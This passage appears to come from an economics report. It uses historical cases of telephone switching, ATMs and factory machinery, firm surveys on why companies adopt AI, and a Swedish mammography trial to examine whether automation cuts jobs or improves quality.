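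AT&T automated telephone switching mainly to stop its costs from climbing, according to *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021). The number of possible connections grows with the square of the number of subscribers, so 45,000 subscribers make more than a billion pairs. In big cities, a call passed through several operators, service got worse as the network grew, and engineers expected a shortage of qualified young women to hire. Manual switching worked well enough in small towns, which is one reason automation took so long.

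The other reason is that the operators' tasks were hard to separate, as in the O-ring model. Operators also timed the calls, wrote the billing tickets and helped callers who were lost. To replace them, AT&T needed new handsets, directories and billing methods. It also had to print letters next to the numbers on the dial so that people could dial exchanges they knew by name.

Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, measured what happened to women telephone operators when local exchanges switched to dial service. They used census records from 1910 to 1940 for 2,846 towns and cities of up to 100,000 people, 261 of which had switched by 1940. The switch took minutes in each place, and its timing was partly a matter of chance. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, while Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, switched in 1939.

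When mechanical switching replaced manual telephone exchanges, the number of operators aged 16 to 25 fell immediately by 50 to 80 percent. This was close to the cut of 70 to 80 percent that AT&T's engineers had predicted in 1917. Operator jobs made up only about 2 percent of employment among young, white, American-born women. But because as many as 40 percent of operators left each year, many more women passed through the job, and its loss may have closed off a first job for 10 to 15 percent of the women in the largest cohorts.

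National totals hid the effect of automatic switching on telephone operators for years. AT&T and its smaller rivals employed roughly 140,000 operators in 1920 and nearly 190,000 in 1930, because the network was growing and two thirds of AT&T's telephones still went through a switchboard.

Feigenbaum and Gross then followed more than 27,000 operators from one census to the next and compared them with working women of similar age and family situation from the same neighborhoods. Ten years later, operators whose cities had switched were less likely to be working at all, and those who did work were more likely to be in lower-paying occupations, with older women faring worst.

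Young women who entered the labor market afterwards were no less likely to be employed. More of them became typists and secretaries, or worked in restaurants. The switch raised productivity little, so cheaper telephone service doesn't explain these jobs. Most of the new secretarial work was in industries that had not employed secretaries before. Feigenbaum and Gross interpret this as new work emerging once these workers were available. The recovery was weaker in manufacturing cities and where the Great Depression had cut demand.

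Operator employment fell because almost none of the task was left for people to do. Operators still handled long-distance calls and emergencies, but those jobs were few and went to more experienced women. All the offsetting jobs were at other employers, so anyone looking only at AT&T's payroll would have seen a much larger loss of work than the women's later employment rates show.

### Bank tellers

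Cash machines took over bank tellers' most common tasks and left the rest to the tellers. American banks began installing the machines in the 1970s and added them quickly from the mid-1990s, eventually reaching more than 400,000. Bessen reports that between 1988 and 2004 the average urban branch went from 20 tellers to 13, while the number of urban branches grew by 43 percent.

The ATM cut the number of tellers per urban branch by 35 percent, while the number of urban branches grew by 43 percent. Together, these changes imply that urban branches would have employed only about 7 percent fewer tellers (0.65 × 1.43 = 0.93). Teller employment overall rose from just under 300,000 in 1970 to about 600,000 in 2010, according to the University of Michigan's *Automated Teller Machine*.

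Bessen gives two reasons. A branch with 13 tellers costs less to run than one with 20, so banks opened more branches to compete for customers. The remaining tellers' work also became more valuable, because they got to know customers, especially small businesses, and sold them other services. Cutting labor per branch was a cost-cutting use, but banks spent much of the saving on better service, with branches closer to customers and tellers who had more time to talk to them.

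Cash machines probably don't explain all of the new branches. During the same years, states and then Congress relaxed the limits on where banks could open branches, and banks might have expanded even if branches hadn't become cheaper to run. The 43 percent figure doesn't come from comparing similar banks with and without cash machines.

The growth ended when customers stopped needing branches. The number of American bank branches peaked above 90,000 around 2010 and has since fallen by roughly 20,000, the Richmond Fed (2025) reports. Teller employment has dropped by nearly 30 percent since 2010, and job postings by almost two thirds, according to the Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller*. The decline since 2010 is clear, but the size of the peak is uncertain because the institute's numbers imply fewer than 500,000 tellers that year, not 600,000.

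The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers*, an outlook from August 2026, counts 339,200 tellers in 2025 and projects 294,500 in 2035, a 13 percent decline, while total employment grows 3 percent. People deposit checks with their phones and visit less often, which reduces the number of branches. Newer machines, and video kiosks that let one teller serve several locations, reduce the number of tellers per branch. For thirty years, growth in the number of branches had offset the decline in tellers per branch, but now both are falling.

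Cloth buyers eventually had enough cloth, whereas bank customers still wanted banking but could get it through a different technology, without the branches where tellers worked. A forecast based only on what a cash machine could do in 1980 would have put the end of tellers thirty years too early. Bessen's 2015 article used tellers as its main example of jobs that survive automation, but branches had already been closing for about five years when it appeared.

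### Finnish manufacturers

*New Evidence on the Effect of Technology on Employment and Skill Demand* (Hirvonen, Stenhammar and Tuhkuri, 2022) studies manufacturing firms in Finland from 1994 to 2018. Most were small or medium-sized and made specialized parts in small batches for large exporters. They bought robots, laser cutters and computer-controlled machine tools, which cut metal to a programmed shape.

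Firms that buy machines tend to be growing already, so simply comparing them with firms that don't would overstate the machines' effect on growth. Hirvonen and colleagues address this problem by studying a subsidy program, part of the European Union's structural funds, that paid for part of a firm's investment in technology. Officials wrote an evaluation of each application, and the researchers used text-matching software to compare winners with rejected applicants whose evaluations were similar. Both groups wanted new machines and had been growing at similar rates, but only the winners received the subsidy, and their investment rose sharply.

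Technology investment prompted by the subsidy raised employment by 23 percent on average. The shares of highly educated staff and production workers didn't change. A typical grant of €100,000 led to 2.3 additional jobs over five years, or about €43,000 per job. The result held when the study compared grant winners with similar firms that had never applied, and for technology investments made outside the program.

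To explain why machines increased employment, the study contrasts two kinds of technological change. In a *process change*, a firm makes the same product with fewer inputs. In a *product change*, it makes something it could not make before. The model assumes that each firm sells its own variety of a good and that customers value variety. A process change makes an existing variety cheaper, which helps employment only if customers buy much more of it. A product change opens a new market, and the firm needs workers to supply it.

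One maker of industrial pistons bought a machine tool, a robot arm, a measuring device and design software. When researchers asked why, the firm described a century of steady improvement in pistons and said, "With the old technologies, we couldn't make these pistons." A piston costs little compared with the engine around it, but a broken one is expensive, so engine makers care about quality. The market for any one piston is limited, and a lower price wouldn't have sold many more. The firm increased both its revenue and its employment by making larger and more effective pistons.

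The piston maker's application was typical. In 91 percent of the texts, the firm was investing to make new products, respond to changing demand or pursue similar aims. Hirvonen and colleagues classified 21,210 randomly chosen applications themselves, by whether the firm wanted to make the same product more productively or to make a new one, and trained software to classify the other 21,699. Program officers wrote the summaries, and the plans they described were binding because firms received money only for verified costs.

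The 91 percent is still the least reliable figure in the study. A company asking a public program for money has little reason to write that it hopes to dismiss people. The category is also broad. It includes firms that buy a second welding robot because orders are up, which expands output without necessarily improving a product. The measured outcomes are stronger evidence. Revenue and exports rose after the investments, and firms introduced new products.

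Hirvonen and colleagues warn that their result may not apply to commodities such as cement or steel, or to high-volume assembly, where cost is critical. About 90 percent of Finnish manufacturing employment is outside commodity production, so the firms they studied were unusually likely to compete on something other than price. The limit also fits Bessen's cases, because his cotton and steel price series cover cotton sheeting and steel rails, which a buyer can get from any mill.

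### Robots in Canadian firms

*The Employment Consequences of Robots* (Dixon, 2020) presents research on Canadian firms' robot investments, mostly between 2000 and 2015, that Dixon also published with Bryan Hong and Lynn Wu. It includes data on what the firms considered important, which few studies of automation have. Firms that invested in robots came to place more weight on improving the quality of their products and services, but no more weight on reducing labor costs.

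Total employment rose at the firms that invested, but the number of managers fell, and the remaining managers each supervised more people. Employment also fell among middle-skilled workers, whom Dixon defines as those in occupations that require vocational training or a short college degree. It rose among workers with less education and those with more.

Dixon links the loss of managers to more consistent quality. A robot doesn't get tired or rush to meet a quota, so it welds the same way at the end of a shift as at the start. Supervisors had spent much of their time catching errors caused by fatigue and haste, so a plant needs less supervision when its product varies less. Owners took over managers' decisions in some firms, and production workers did in others.

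Here the quality gain itself reduced the need for one kind of labor, much as better answers in the support department cut the number of repeat tickets. The losses among middle-skilled workers are closer to ordinary substitution, because machines took over precise, repetitive work that technicians and machinists had needed years to learn.

The Canadian study is weaker causal evidence than the Finnish one because it reports associations, and a growing firm may buy robots and hire people for the same reason. Its evidence on motive is also limited to broad priorities, and a manager could have wanted both better welds and a smaller payroll. But it does show that robots, which most people associate with replacing workers, went with a focus on quality across a whole national economy.

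### Valve makers

Ann Bartel, Casey Ichniowski and Kathryn Shaw (2007), in *How Does Information Technology Affect Productivity?*, studied how computerized machinery changed work in American valve-making plants. The industry suits the question because plants can sell either long runs of standard valves or small custom orders.

Plants that bought the new equipment needed less time to set up a machine for a job, run it and inspect the result. These time savings would by themselves reduce labor per unit, but the same plants also moved toward customized valves, largely because setup took less time.

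Suppose setting up a machine takes ten hours and each valve then takes half an hour. An order of 1,000 valves takes 510 hours and an order of ten takes 15. If new controls cut the setup to two hours, the large order takes 502 hours, a saving of less than 2 percent, while the small order takes seven, a saving of more than half. Since the plant saves a much larger share of its time on small custom orders than on its standard line, it looks for customers who need unusual valves.

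Saving time and improving the product are hard to separate in this case, because the time saved made the better product affordable. Researchers who measured only minutes per valve would have classified the machinery as cost-cutting. The plants also demanded more technical and problem-solving skills from machine operators and adopted new personnel practices to support those skills.

The valve study's main results concern production times, products and skills. They don't establish whether the plants ended up with more workers. Bessen cites the study as evidence that manufacturers use information technology to create new products. He suggests that new varieties may be one reason the link between computers and job losses in manufacturing was not stronger.

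### Adopters grew while competitors shrank

Canadian firms that bought robots and Finnish firms that won subsidies added staff, but a firm that cut its prices and took customers from its rivals would do the same. French data cover both the firms that adopted robots and their competitors. Daron Acemoglu, Claire Lelarge and Pascual Restrepo (2020), in *Competing with Robots*, examined 55,390 French manufacturing firms, of which 598 adopted robots between 2010 and 2015. The adopters were large firms and accounted for 20 percent of manufacturing employment.

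Firms that adopted robots increased their output, productivity and employment, while their competitors lost ground. A rise of 20 percentage points in the share of an industry that uses robots was associated with a fall of about 3 percent in the industry's employment. Adopters took enough business from their competitors, an effect called business stealing, to turn the job gains at adopting firms into a net loss across the industry.

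The French adopters also differed from the Finnish firms in that labor's share of the value they produced fell and production workers became a smaller part of their staff. These changes suggest that the robots replaced labor in existing production and that the firms grew because lower costs increased their sales. A rising headcount at an adopting firm is therefore poor evidence that the firm used the technology to improve quality.

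The French result makes the Finnish and Canadian studies weaker evidence about whole economies. Hirvonen and colleagues say that technology could replace labor across the economy even if it doesn't within the firms they observe. The firms they studied also increased exports, so some of the new jobs in Finland may have replaced jobs at a supplier in Germany or Sweden. Dixon raises the same possibility for Canada and notes that studies of whole regions and industries had often found job losses, including an American estimate that one robot replaced about six workers.

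This objection applies less to product change that creates new demand, as when a better piston lets an engine maker build a new kind of engine. The Finnish data don't show how much of the growth came from new demand.

### What decided the outcome, and what AI changes

Unmet demand sustained employment in cotton, steel and cars for as long as it lasted. Employment at the piston maker, and probably at many other Finnish firms, depended on buyers who could recognize a better part and would pay for it. Valve plants and Canadian firms that bought robots also competed on quality or variety. When AT&T automated local calls, subscribers got much the same call and dialed it themselves, so AT&T had nothing more to sell them that needed a local operator.

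The effect on employment depended less on the technology itself than on whether people still did some of the work. In Finland a robot arm helped make a new kind of piston, while in France robot arms were associated with a shrinking share of production workers. A computer that shortens machine setup can lead a firm to employ fewer machinists or to make more kinds of valve. Bessen finds that, of the 271 occupations in the 1950 census, only elevator operator had disappeared by 2010 largely because of automation. In the others, people kept some of the tasks, so demand could still create jobs for them.

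AI weakens that last condition. Bessen wrote in 2019 that most AI applications automated only some of an occupation's tasks. He limited his analysis to the next ten or twenty years because AI might later replace people completely in many more occupations, and demand would then no longer affect employment in those jobs. AI systems can now do much longer and more varied tasks, so for some occupations, what happened to jobs in telephone exchanges may be a better guide than what happened in cotton mills.

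The women who could no longer become operators found work as typists and secretaries, because mechanical switching only connected calls. A language model that answers customers' questions can also write letters, keep schedules and enter data, so it affects some of the same occupations that absorbed displaced workers in the 1920s and 1930s. Feigenbaum and Gross note that the jobs at stake in telephone switching were a smaller share of employment than those AI might affect. But they also point out that switching was purely labor-replacing and eliminated local operators more abruptly than most occupations now at risk are likely to disappear, whereas AI will probably affect different kinds of work in different ways.

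The evidence for the quality path comes almost entirely from physical machines in factories. Hirvonen and colleagues say their results don't directly apply to digital technology, offices or the future. A machine tool is a large purchase that a firm makes when it expects to grow, while a firm can subscribe to an AI tool at little cost even while planning layoffs. Quality is also easier to check in a piston, which factory customers can measure, than in a legal memo or a consultant's report, which clients often can't judge until much later, if ever.

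Speed may matter most for the cost path. In the cloth example, employment rises to its peak and then falls to about half that peak by the time the price reaches a twelfth of its starting level. If productivity grows by 2.9 percent a year, as it did in American cotton textiles between 1820 and 1995, that takes 87 years, long enough for most weavers to retire before the decline reaches them. At 30 percent a year, the rise and fall would take less than ten years, and the same people would be hired and then dismissed.

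## What firms say they use AI for

Firms that buy AI seldom have to explain why, unlike the Finnish firms, which had to explain why they wanted a machine before the government would help pay for it. Castellacci's review found that few researchers have asked firms why they buy AI. Most of the direct evidence on their motives comes from surveys of managers by the US Census Bureau, central banks and universities. None of the large surveys included a question about how a firm divides the time AI saves, so any estimate of the quality share (θ) is inferred from answers to other questions.

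### Motives in the Annual Business Survey

In their 2019 Annual Business Survey, the Census Bureau and the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES) asked more than 300,000 American companies whether they had used AI between 2016 and 2018. Only 3.2 percent had, according to *Automation and the Workforce* (Acemoglu, Anderson and colleagues, 2022). Companies that had used AI chose their reasons from a list. The shares below are from the NCSES table *Motivation for artificial intelligence technology adoption and utilization*.

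| AI users citing each reason, 2016–18 | Quality or reliability of processes | Upgrade outdated processes | Automate tasks performed by labor | Wider range of goods or services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All industries | 49.4% | 37.1% | 27.6% | 23.9% |
| Manufacturing | 54.8% | 47.5% | 38.3% | 25.5% |
| Information | 52.9% | 42.0% | 36.9% | 38.1% |
| Health care and social assistance | 54.5% | 35.2% | 24.8% | 17.8% |
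| Legal services | 39.4% | 37.7% | 29.6% | 13.3% |
| Accounting and payroll services | 55.9% | 43.2% | 40.2% | 14.7% |
| Computer systems design | 61.6% | 38.1% | 33.9% | 37.7% |

Another 11.8 percent of users cited standards or accreditation, and 18.2 percent had some other reason.

Quality leads in every row, but this does not show that firms mostly choose the quality-augmenting use, because the option refers to the quality of *processes*, and a better process need not make a better product. Suppose an insurer uses AI to catch mistakes in claim forms. Its process becomes more reliable, its customers receive the same payments as before, and it needs fewer clerks to correct errors. That is a cost-cutting use, but the insurer could truthfully choose quality on the survey. The 2019 list had no option for better goods or services. The nearest was a wider range of them, which half as many firms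 chose.

Using AI to automate labor is an equally weak sign that a firm is cutting costs. Acemoglu and colleagues report that most AI-using firms in the survey said their number of workers hadn't changed, and the rest were split between increases and decreases.

Companies could also choose several reasons. The shares for all industries add up to 168 percent, so the average AI user chose about 1.7. In furniture making, 79.1 percent cited process quality and 69.4 percent cited automation, so at least 48.5 percent cited both. Across all industries, the shares are too low to show how many firms cited both. Anywhere from none to all of the firms that cited automation may also have cited process quality.

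The industries differ as the models would predict. Accounting firms cited automation almost three times as often as new services, while computer systems design firms cited new services slightly more often. Software customers keep finding uses for new features, but a client who needs a tax return filed has little use for new kinds of tax return.

The 27.6 percent for automation is calculated with every firm weighted equally, whether it has five employees or 50,000. When Acemoglu and colleagues weighted AI-using firms by employment, the share that had adopted AI for automation was 55 percent, so large firms were much more likely to give this reason. They may select more reasons because they run more AI applications, but a jobs forecast should still use the weighted figure, since large firms employ most of the workers whose jobs are in question.

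The Census Bureau repeated the questions in its 2023 survey, which covers 2020 to 2022. This time the reasons included the quality or reliability of goods and services, but AI users still cited process quality most often, at 45.8 percent. Among robot users, 50.8 percent cited automation, 43.6 percent better processes and 41.8 percent better goods or services, although the differences among the three were not statistically significant.

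OpenAI released ChatGPT a month before that period ended, so both surveys cover AI from before most firms had a language model that could write a letter or a program. They provide little evidence of why firms pay for one now.

### Did industries do what their firms intended?

*AI Expectations and Outcomes*, a 2026 working paper by Highfill and Samuels at the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), matches the motives that each industry's AI users gave in 2019 to official accounts of how that industry grew afterwards. These accounts divide output growth into contributions from labor, capital and purchased inputs. The growth that these inputs don't explain is called *total factor productivity*.

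Total factor productivity and labor productivity later grew faster in industries where AI users put relatively more weight on expanding their goods or services, TechInformed reports. This was the clearest link in the study. In industries where firms had stressed automating labor, Highfill and Samuels found no statistically significant fall in labor's contribution to growth, but those industries used more capital and bought fewer services from other companies.

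The drop in purchased services may matter for jobs because a firm that automates its bookkeeping might cancel a contract with an outside bookkeeper instead of dismissing its own staff. The job would then be lost in a different industry. Highfill and Samuels did not test this explanation.

The test was unlikely to detect much. AI users were 3.2 percent of firms and employed 12.6 percent of workers, so even a large effect at those firms would have been small in an industry's totals. The finding on new goods and services may not reflect an effect of AI, because industries that use AI for new products, such as software, differ from others in many ways and might have grown faster without it. The authors call some results inconclusive, and BEA's *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use* advises forecasters to account for the inconsistency of firms' expectations.

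### The Census Bureau's 2026 supplement

More recent evidence comes from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which contacts about 1.2 million businesses in rotation. From November 17, 2025 to February 8, 2026, the survey included an added set of questions on AI, according to the *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026). About 117,000 businesses answered, a response rate of around 10 percent.

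*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that 66 percent of firms used AI solely to augment workers' tasks, and that only 2 percent reported job cuts because of AI. Both figures have been widely repeated, and both depend on which firms are in the denominator.

The 66 percent of firms that reported only augmentation is a share of the firms that reported some effect of AI on tasks, as TechInformed's *Small businesses report AI related changes to roles and workload* points out. Among firms with an effect on tasks, 91 percent reported some augmentation, alone or alongside other effects. Among all AI users, the share was 44 percent, according to Tabarrok (2026), who tabulated the same data in *AI and Employment*. Together, these two figures imply that about 48 percent of AI users reported any effect on tasks. Firms that solely augment are therefore about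 32 percent of AI users, and about half of AI users reported no effect on tasks.

The 2 percent is almost certainly a share of AI users as well, although TechInformed describes it as a share of all firms, which would make it 11 percent of AI users. When the Census Bureau asked the same question two years earlier, about 5 percent of firms used AI and 5.4 percent reported a change in employment. If the 5.4 percent had been a share of all firms, practically every AI user would have hired or cut staff because of AI.

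| Result | Share | Share of which firms? | Approximate share of all firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used AI in at least one business function | 18% | All firms | 18% |
| AI supplemented work an employee already does | 44% | AI users | 8% |
| AI only augmented tasks | 66% | AI users reporting an effect on tasks | 6% |
| AI took over a task an employee used to do | 10% | AI users | 2% |
| AI increased total employment | 2.3% | AI users | 0.4% |
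| AI reduced total employment | 2.0% | AI users | 0.4% |

Even with the right denominators, job cuts attributed to AI were rare in early 2026, and about as many firms reported job gains from it. The results hardly change when Tabarrok weights firms by employment. They leave out some losses because the question covered only the previous six months and recorded the direction of the change but not its size. A manager who left a post empty because of AI might also have reported no change.

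Among firms that used generative AI, 85 percent used it for writing and editing, the most common use. Augmentation of this kind can accompany staff cuts as well as better work, as the layoffs at Block showed.

#### Company-wide deployment and workers' own use

In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney and colleagues use the supplement to compare firms by how many business functions used AI, how much they had invested in operating it, and how many kinds of task their workers used it for. Job cuts were more common at firms that had deployed AI across more functions and invested more in operating it. Workers' own use had no significant link to job cuts after accounting for the other two measures.

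This fits Demirer and colleagues' distinction between the short run and the long run. Workers who use AI on their own speed up their existing jobs, whereas a firm that builds AI into billing, purchasing and customer service has to reorganize that work and can decide then how many people it needs. Most firms haven't reached that stage. According to Tabarrok, 64 percent of adopters had made no changes to their business in order to use AI, and 15 percent had built new workflows.

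The wider deployment may not have caused the job cuts, since a firm under pressure to save money may do both as parts of the same plan. The number of cases is also small. If the respondents resembled firms in general, 2 percent of the AI users among 117,000 businesses would be only about 400 firms.

Still only a tenth of firms that use AI say it has taken over employees' tasks, but it has taken over more tasks at those firms than before. The share of them saying AI had replaced a large number of tasks rose from 2.4 percent to 7.1 percent in two years, and the share reporting a moderate number rose from 13 to 22 percent.

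#### Expected and actual effects on jobs

The Census Bureau has asked firms about AI since 2023, so their forecasts can be checked against later use. Firms have become good at predicting whether they will use AI. In late 2025, just over 20 percent expected to be using it six months later, and just over 21 percent were, according to TechInformed.

Firms were much worse at predicting AI's effect on jobs. In the first supplement, from the winter of 2023–24, about 5 percent of AI users reported a change in employment and about 12 percent expected one soon, according to an abstract quoted in Healthcare Economist's *Impact of AI on the economy*. Two years later, 4.3 percent reported a change. The comparison isn't exact, because in November 2025 the bureau broadened its question from AI used in producing goods or services to AI used in any business function. That raised the measured share of firms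 using AI from about 10 percent to 18 percent and brought in lighter users. But even if none of the added firms had changed employment, the share among the original kind of user would be under 8 percent, well below the 12 percent that had expected a change.

### What small businesses say happened to the saved time

In May and June 2026, Ipsos polled 750 owners and operators of American small businesses for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce Foundation. Among those whose employees finished tasks faster or did better work because of AI, 65 percent said employees used the gain to produce more or higher-quality work, TechInformed reports. Fifty-six percent said employees used it for more learning, planning or review, 38 percent for new responsibilities, and 36 percent to avoid overtime. Thirty percent said employees took more breaks or dealt with personal tasks.

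In a separate Foundation survey of 1,070 small-business employees, 59 percent of those who reported gains said they had produced more or better work. Employees might be expected to describe a firm less favorably than its owner would, so their rough agreement with owners makes the result somewhat more credible.

These answers suggest that small firms seldom turn all the saved time into lower labor costs. They are less useful for distinguishing quality from quantity, because "more or higher-quality work" combines the output-expanding and quality-augmenting uses in one answer. Avoiding overtime is a cost-cutting use if the overtime was paid, and it reduces hours without changing headcount. Ipsos collected opinions, not records of hours or output, and surveyed only companies with up to 500 employees, which are the least likely to expect job cuts.

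### What executives expect

Surveys of executives have produced much higher adoption rates than the Census Bureau's. The Federal Reserve (2026) compared the bureau's estimate of 18 percent of firms with an estimate of 78 percent from a survey of executives. The 78 percent figure weights firms by employment, but that explains only part of the difference, since the bureau's figure is 32 percent when weighted the same way. Executive surveys thus use a broader category of "AI user" than the supplement does.

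The largest of these studies, *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), covers senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. The executives all answered the same questions between November 2025 and January 2026, in a survey run with the countries' central banks and with universities. Over 90 percent said AI had not affected employment at their firms in the past three years, and 89 percent said it had not affected productivity, measured as sales per employee.

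The same executives expected larger effects over the next three years. On average they predicted that AI would raise productivity by 1.4 percent and output by 0.8 percent, and reduce employment by 0.7 percent. The fall in employment would mean about 1.75 million fewer jobs across the four countries by 2028. American employees who answered the same questions expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5 percent.

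The executives' expectations for productivity and output imply that about half of the expected 1.4 percent productivity gain will go into more output and half into fewer jobs. If they planned to keep everyone and sell more, output would rise by the full 1.4 percent and employment wouldn't change. A forecast that converted the whole gain into job losses would predict a 1.4 percent fall in employment, about twice the loss the executives expect.

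This doesn't determine how much of the gain goes into quality. "Output" here is best understood as sales, which rise when a firm sells more units or charges more for better ones. Two hypothetical firms, both with labor at 60 percent of cost as in the earlier examples, could have very different plans and give identical answers.

| | Price-cutter | Improver |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved per unit | 3.5% | 1.4% |
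| Share of it spent on quality (θ) | 0 | one half |
| Price | −2.1% | +0.7% |
| Units sold | +2.8% | 0 |
| Sales revenue | +0.7% | +0.7% |
| Employment | −0.7% | −0.7% |
| Sales per employee | +1.4% | +1.4% |

The firm that cuts prices passes all its savings on to customers, whose demand elasticity is about 1.3. The firm that improves quality spends half the time it saves on making a better product, sells the same number and charges slightly more. The survey's averages are consistent with either firm, or with a mixture of firms that grow and firms that shrink.

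Some evidence on prices suggests that firms use AI more to cut costs than to improve quality. Highfill and Samuels, in *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices*, found that industries that use AI more intensively charge lower prices, partly because their labor and materials costs contribute less. But an industry average could hide many firms that use AI to improve quality.

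These expectations deserve only moderate weight. The executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten had seen no effect so far. Each also answered only for their own firm, and business stealing could make total employment fall by more than the average answer implies.

### The CFO survey

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, asked more directly about firms' motives. They used a panel of American finance executives that Duke University and the Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and Atlanta survey every quarter. They combined the panel's answers from the end of 2025 with a supplementary sample, for a total of 734 executives, most of them chief financial officers (CFOs). About 24 percent of the full panel responded.

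Executives at firms that had invested in AI rated possible reasons from 0, for no influence, to 4, for extremely important:

| Motive for investing in AI | Large firms (500 or more employees) | Small firms |
|---|---|---|
| Improve production efficiency | 2.93 | 2.84 |
| Improve labor productivity | 2.78 | 2.66 |
| Reach or serve customers better | 2.51 | 2.29 |
| Develop or improve products and services | 2.37 | 2.26 |
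| Reduce labor costs | 2.30 | 1.86 |

*How Might AI Change the Workplace?*, a summary for the Atlanta Fed, concludes that the main driver of investment was productivity, not cost reduction. That describes the ratings fairly but is a weak guide to jobs, because output per worker rises both when the same staff produce more and when fewer people produce the same amount. An executive who plans layoffs and one who plans to expand could both give labor productivity a 4.

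The last two rows are more useful. Small firms clearly cared more about improving their products than about reducing labor costs. Large firms rated the two almost equally, which is consistent with the greater weight that large firms gave to automation in 2016–18.

Large and small firms also expected different effects on jobs from nearly the same gain:

| Expected effect of AI in 2026 | Large firms | Small firms |
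|---|---|---|
| Output per worker | +3.1% | +3.0% |
| Revenue | +1.8% | +1.8% |
| Quality of product or service | +1.6% | +0.9% |
| Total employment | −0.7% | +0.1% |

Weighted to represent the whole economy, these answers imply about 500,000 fewer jobs in 2026, or less than 0.4 percent of employment. The 95 percent confidence interval is wide, at roughly 260,000 to 740,000.

In each column, the gain in output per worker is larger than the changes in revenue and employment explain, and the remainder may include some quality-augmenting use. In large firms, a 1.8 percent rise in revenue and a 0.7 percent fall in employment should raise revenue per worker by about 2.5 percent, but executives expected output per worker to rise by 3.1 percent. The gap is larger in small firms, where revenue per worker rises by 1.7 percent and reported output per worker by 3.0 percent. Roughly 1.2 points of the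 small firms' gain therefore goes into neither higher revenue nor fewer workers.

Baslandze and colleagues think the difference reflects revenue that will arrive later and quality improvements that sales don't yet capture. If so, small firms use a substantial part of the gain to do better work that customers aren't paying extra for. But the same difference would appear if firms lowered their prices, if employees spent the saved time learning the tools, or if executives overrated AI. The percentages are also approximate because respondents chose from ranges such as "1 to 5 percent", which the researchers converted to midpoints.

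Firms' motives for using AI were linked to different results. Firms that rated product development as very or extremely important expected revenue per worker to grow about 1.2 percentage points more in 2026 than other firms that invested in AI, and those that emphasized customers expected about 1.1 points more. An emphasis on reducing labor costs had no significant link to productivity. Expected job losses were concentrated at firms that emphasized efficiency and lower labor costs, and were mainly in routine clerical work.

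The executives' descriptions of their plans show the same concentration. Half wrote that AI would not replace any roles at their firm, and 44 percent named roles that it would replace. They mentioned office and administrative jobs twice as often among the roles AI would replace as among those it would enhance. For management, architecture and engineering jobs, they mentioned enhancement at least seven times as often as replacement.

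Each executive gave both the motive and the expected result in the same questionnaire, so the two may match partly because executives kept their answers consistent. An executive who has said that AI is for cutting labor costs is unlikely to predict more hiring a few questions later. The link would be more convincing if a firm's stated motive predicted later changes in its payroll. Of these studies, only the BEA's compared motives with later records, and it could do so only for whole industries.

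## What experiments show about quality and time saved

Few managers measure whether AI makes their staff faster or their products better, but researchers can measure both in experiments. They randomly assign who gets the AI, then time and grade the work, so any difference between the groups that is too large to be due to chance comes from the tool. In several of the best experiments, the work became both faster and better. Few of these experiments ran long enough to record how employers responded.

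### One reader or two

Sweden offers women aged 40 to 74 a mammogram every 18 to 24 months, and two radiologists normally read each one. The second reader catches some cancers that the first misses but doubles the reading work, and many countries are short of breast radiologists.

MASAI, the first randomized trial of AI in mammography screening, enrolled almost 106,000 women at four Swedish sites in 2021 and 2022. For half of them, two readers checked each scan, as usual. For the other half, a commercial AI program scored each scan's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read the about 7 percent that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the program also marked suspicious spots on the riskier scans.

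*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported what the radiologists found. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the cancers doctors diagnosed later, before the next screening or within two years.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
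| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Readings per woman | 1.15 | 2.07 |
| Later cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all cancers caught at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

With AI-supported screen reading, detection improved, false alarms hardly changed, and radiologists did 44 percent fewer readings. An interim report on the first 80,000 women, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023), had already shown the drop in readings.

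The benefit to patients is less certain than the gain in detection. The trial's main outcome, the number of cancers that surface between screenings, was 12 percent lower in the AI group, but the result is compatible with anything from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more. The two groups should have started with about the same number of cancers, yet doctors found about 65 more in the AI group, including those diagnosed later. Some of these would otherwise have been found at the next screening, and finding them sooner is the purpose of the program. Others may be slow tumors that would never have harmed anyone. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the least aggressive kind of in situ cancer (cancer that has not spread into the surrounding tissue). Among invasive cancers, however, the lowest grade increased the most, from 67 in the other group to 100 in the AI group.

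The labor saving came from a rule that most scans needed only one radiologist. Reading times were not measured, so Lång and colleagues assumed a rate of 50 scans an hour and estimated that the interim saving equaled 4.6 months of one radiologist's work.

Other rules would have divided the gain differently. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a systematic review, distinguishes programs where AI acts as an independent second reader, sorts scans by risk, or marks the images for both radiologists. In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, by Karin Dembrower and colleagues, two radiologists and an AI program each read every scan from the same 55,581 women. A scan with a high enough AI score went to a consensus discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes. The researchers could therefore compare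 what each combination of readers would have found.

| Readers | Radiologist readings per scan | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 2 | 250 |
| AI alone | 0 | 246 |
| One radiologist and AI | 1 | 261 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 2 | 269 |

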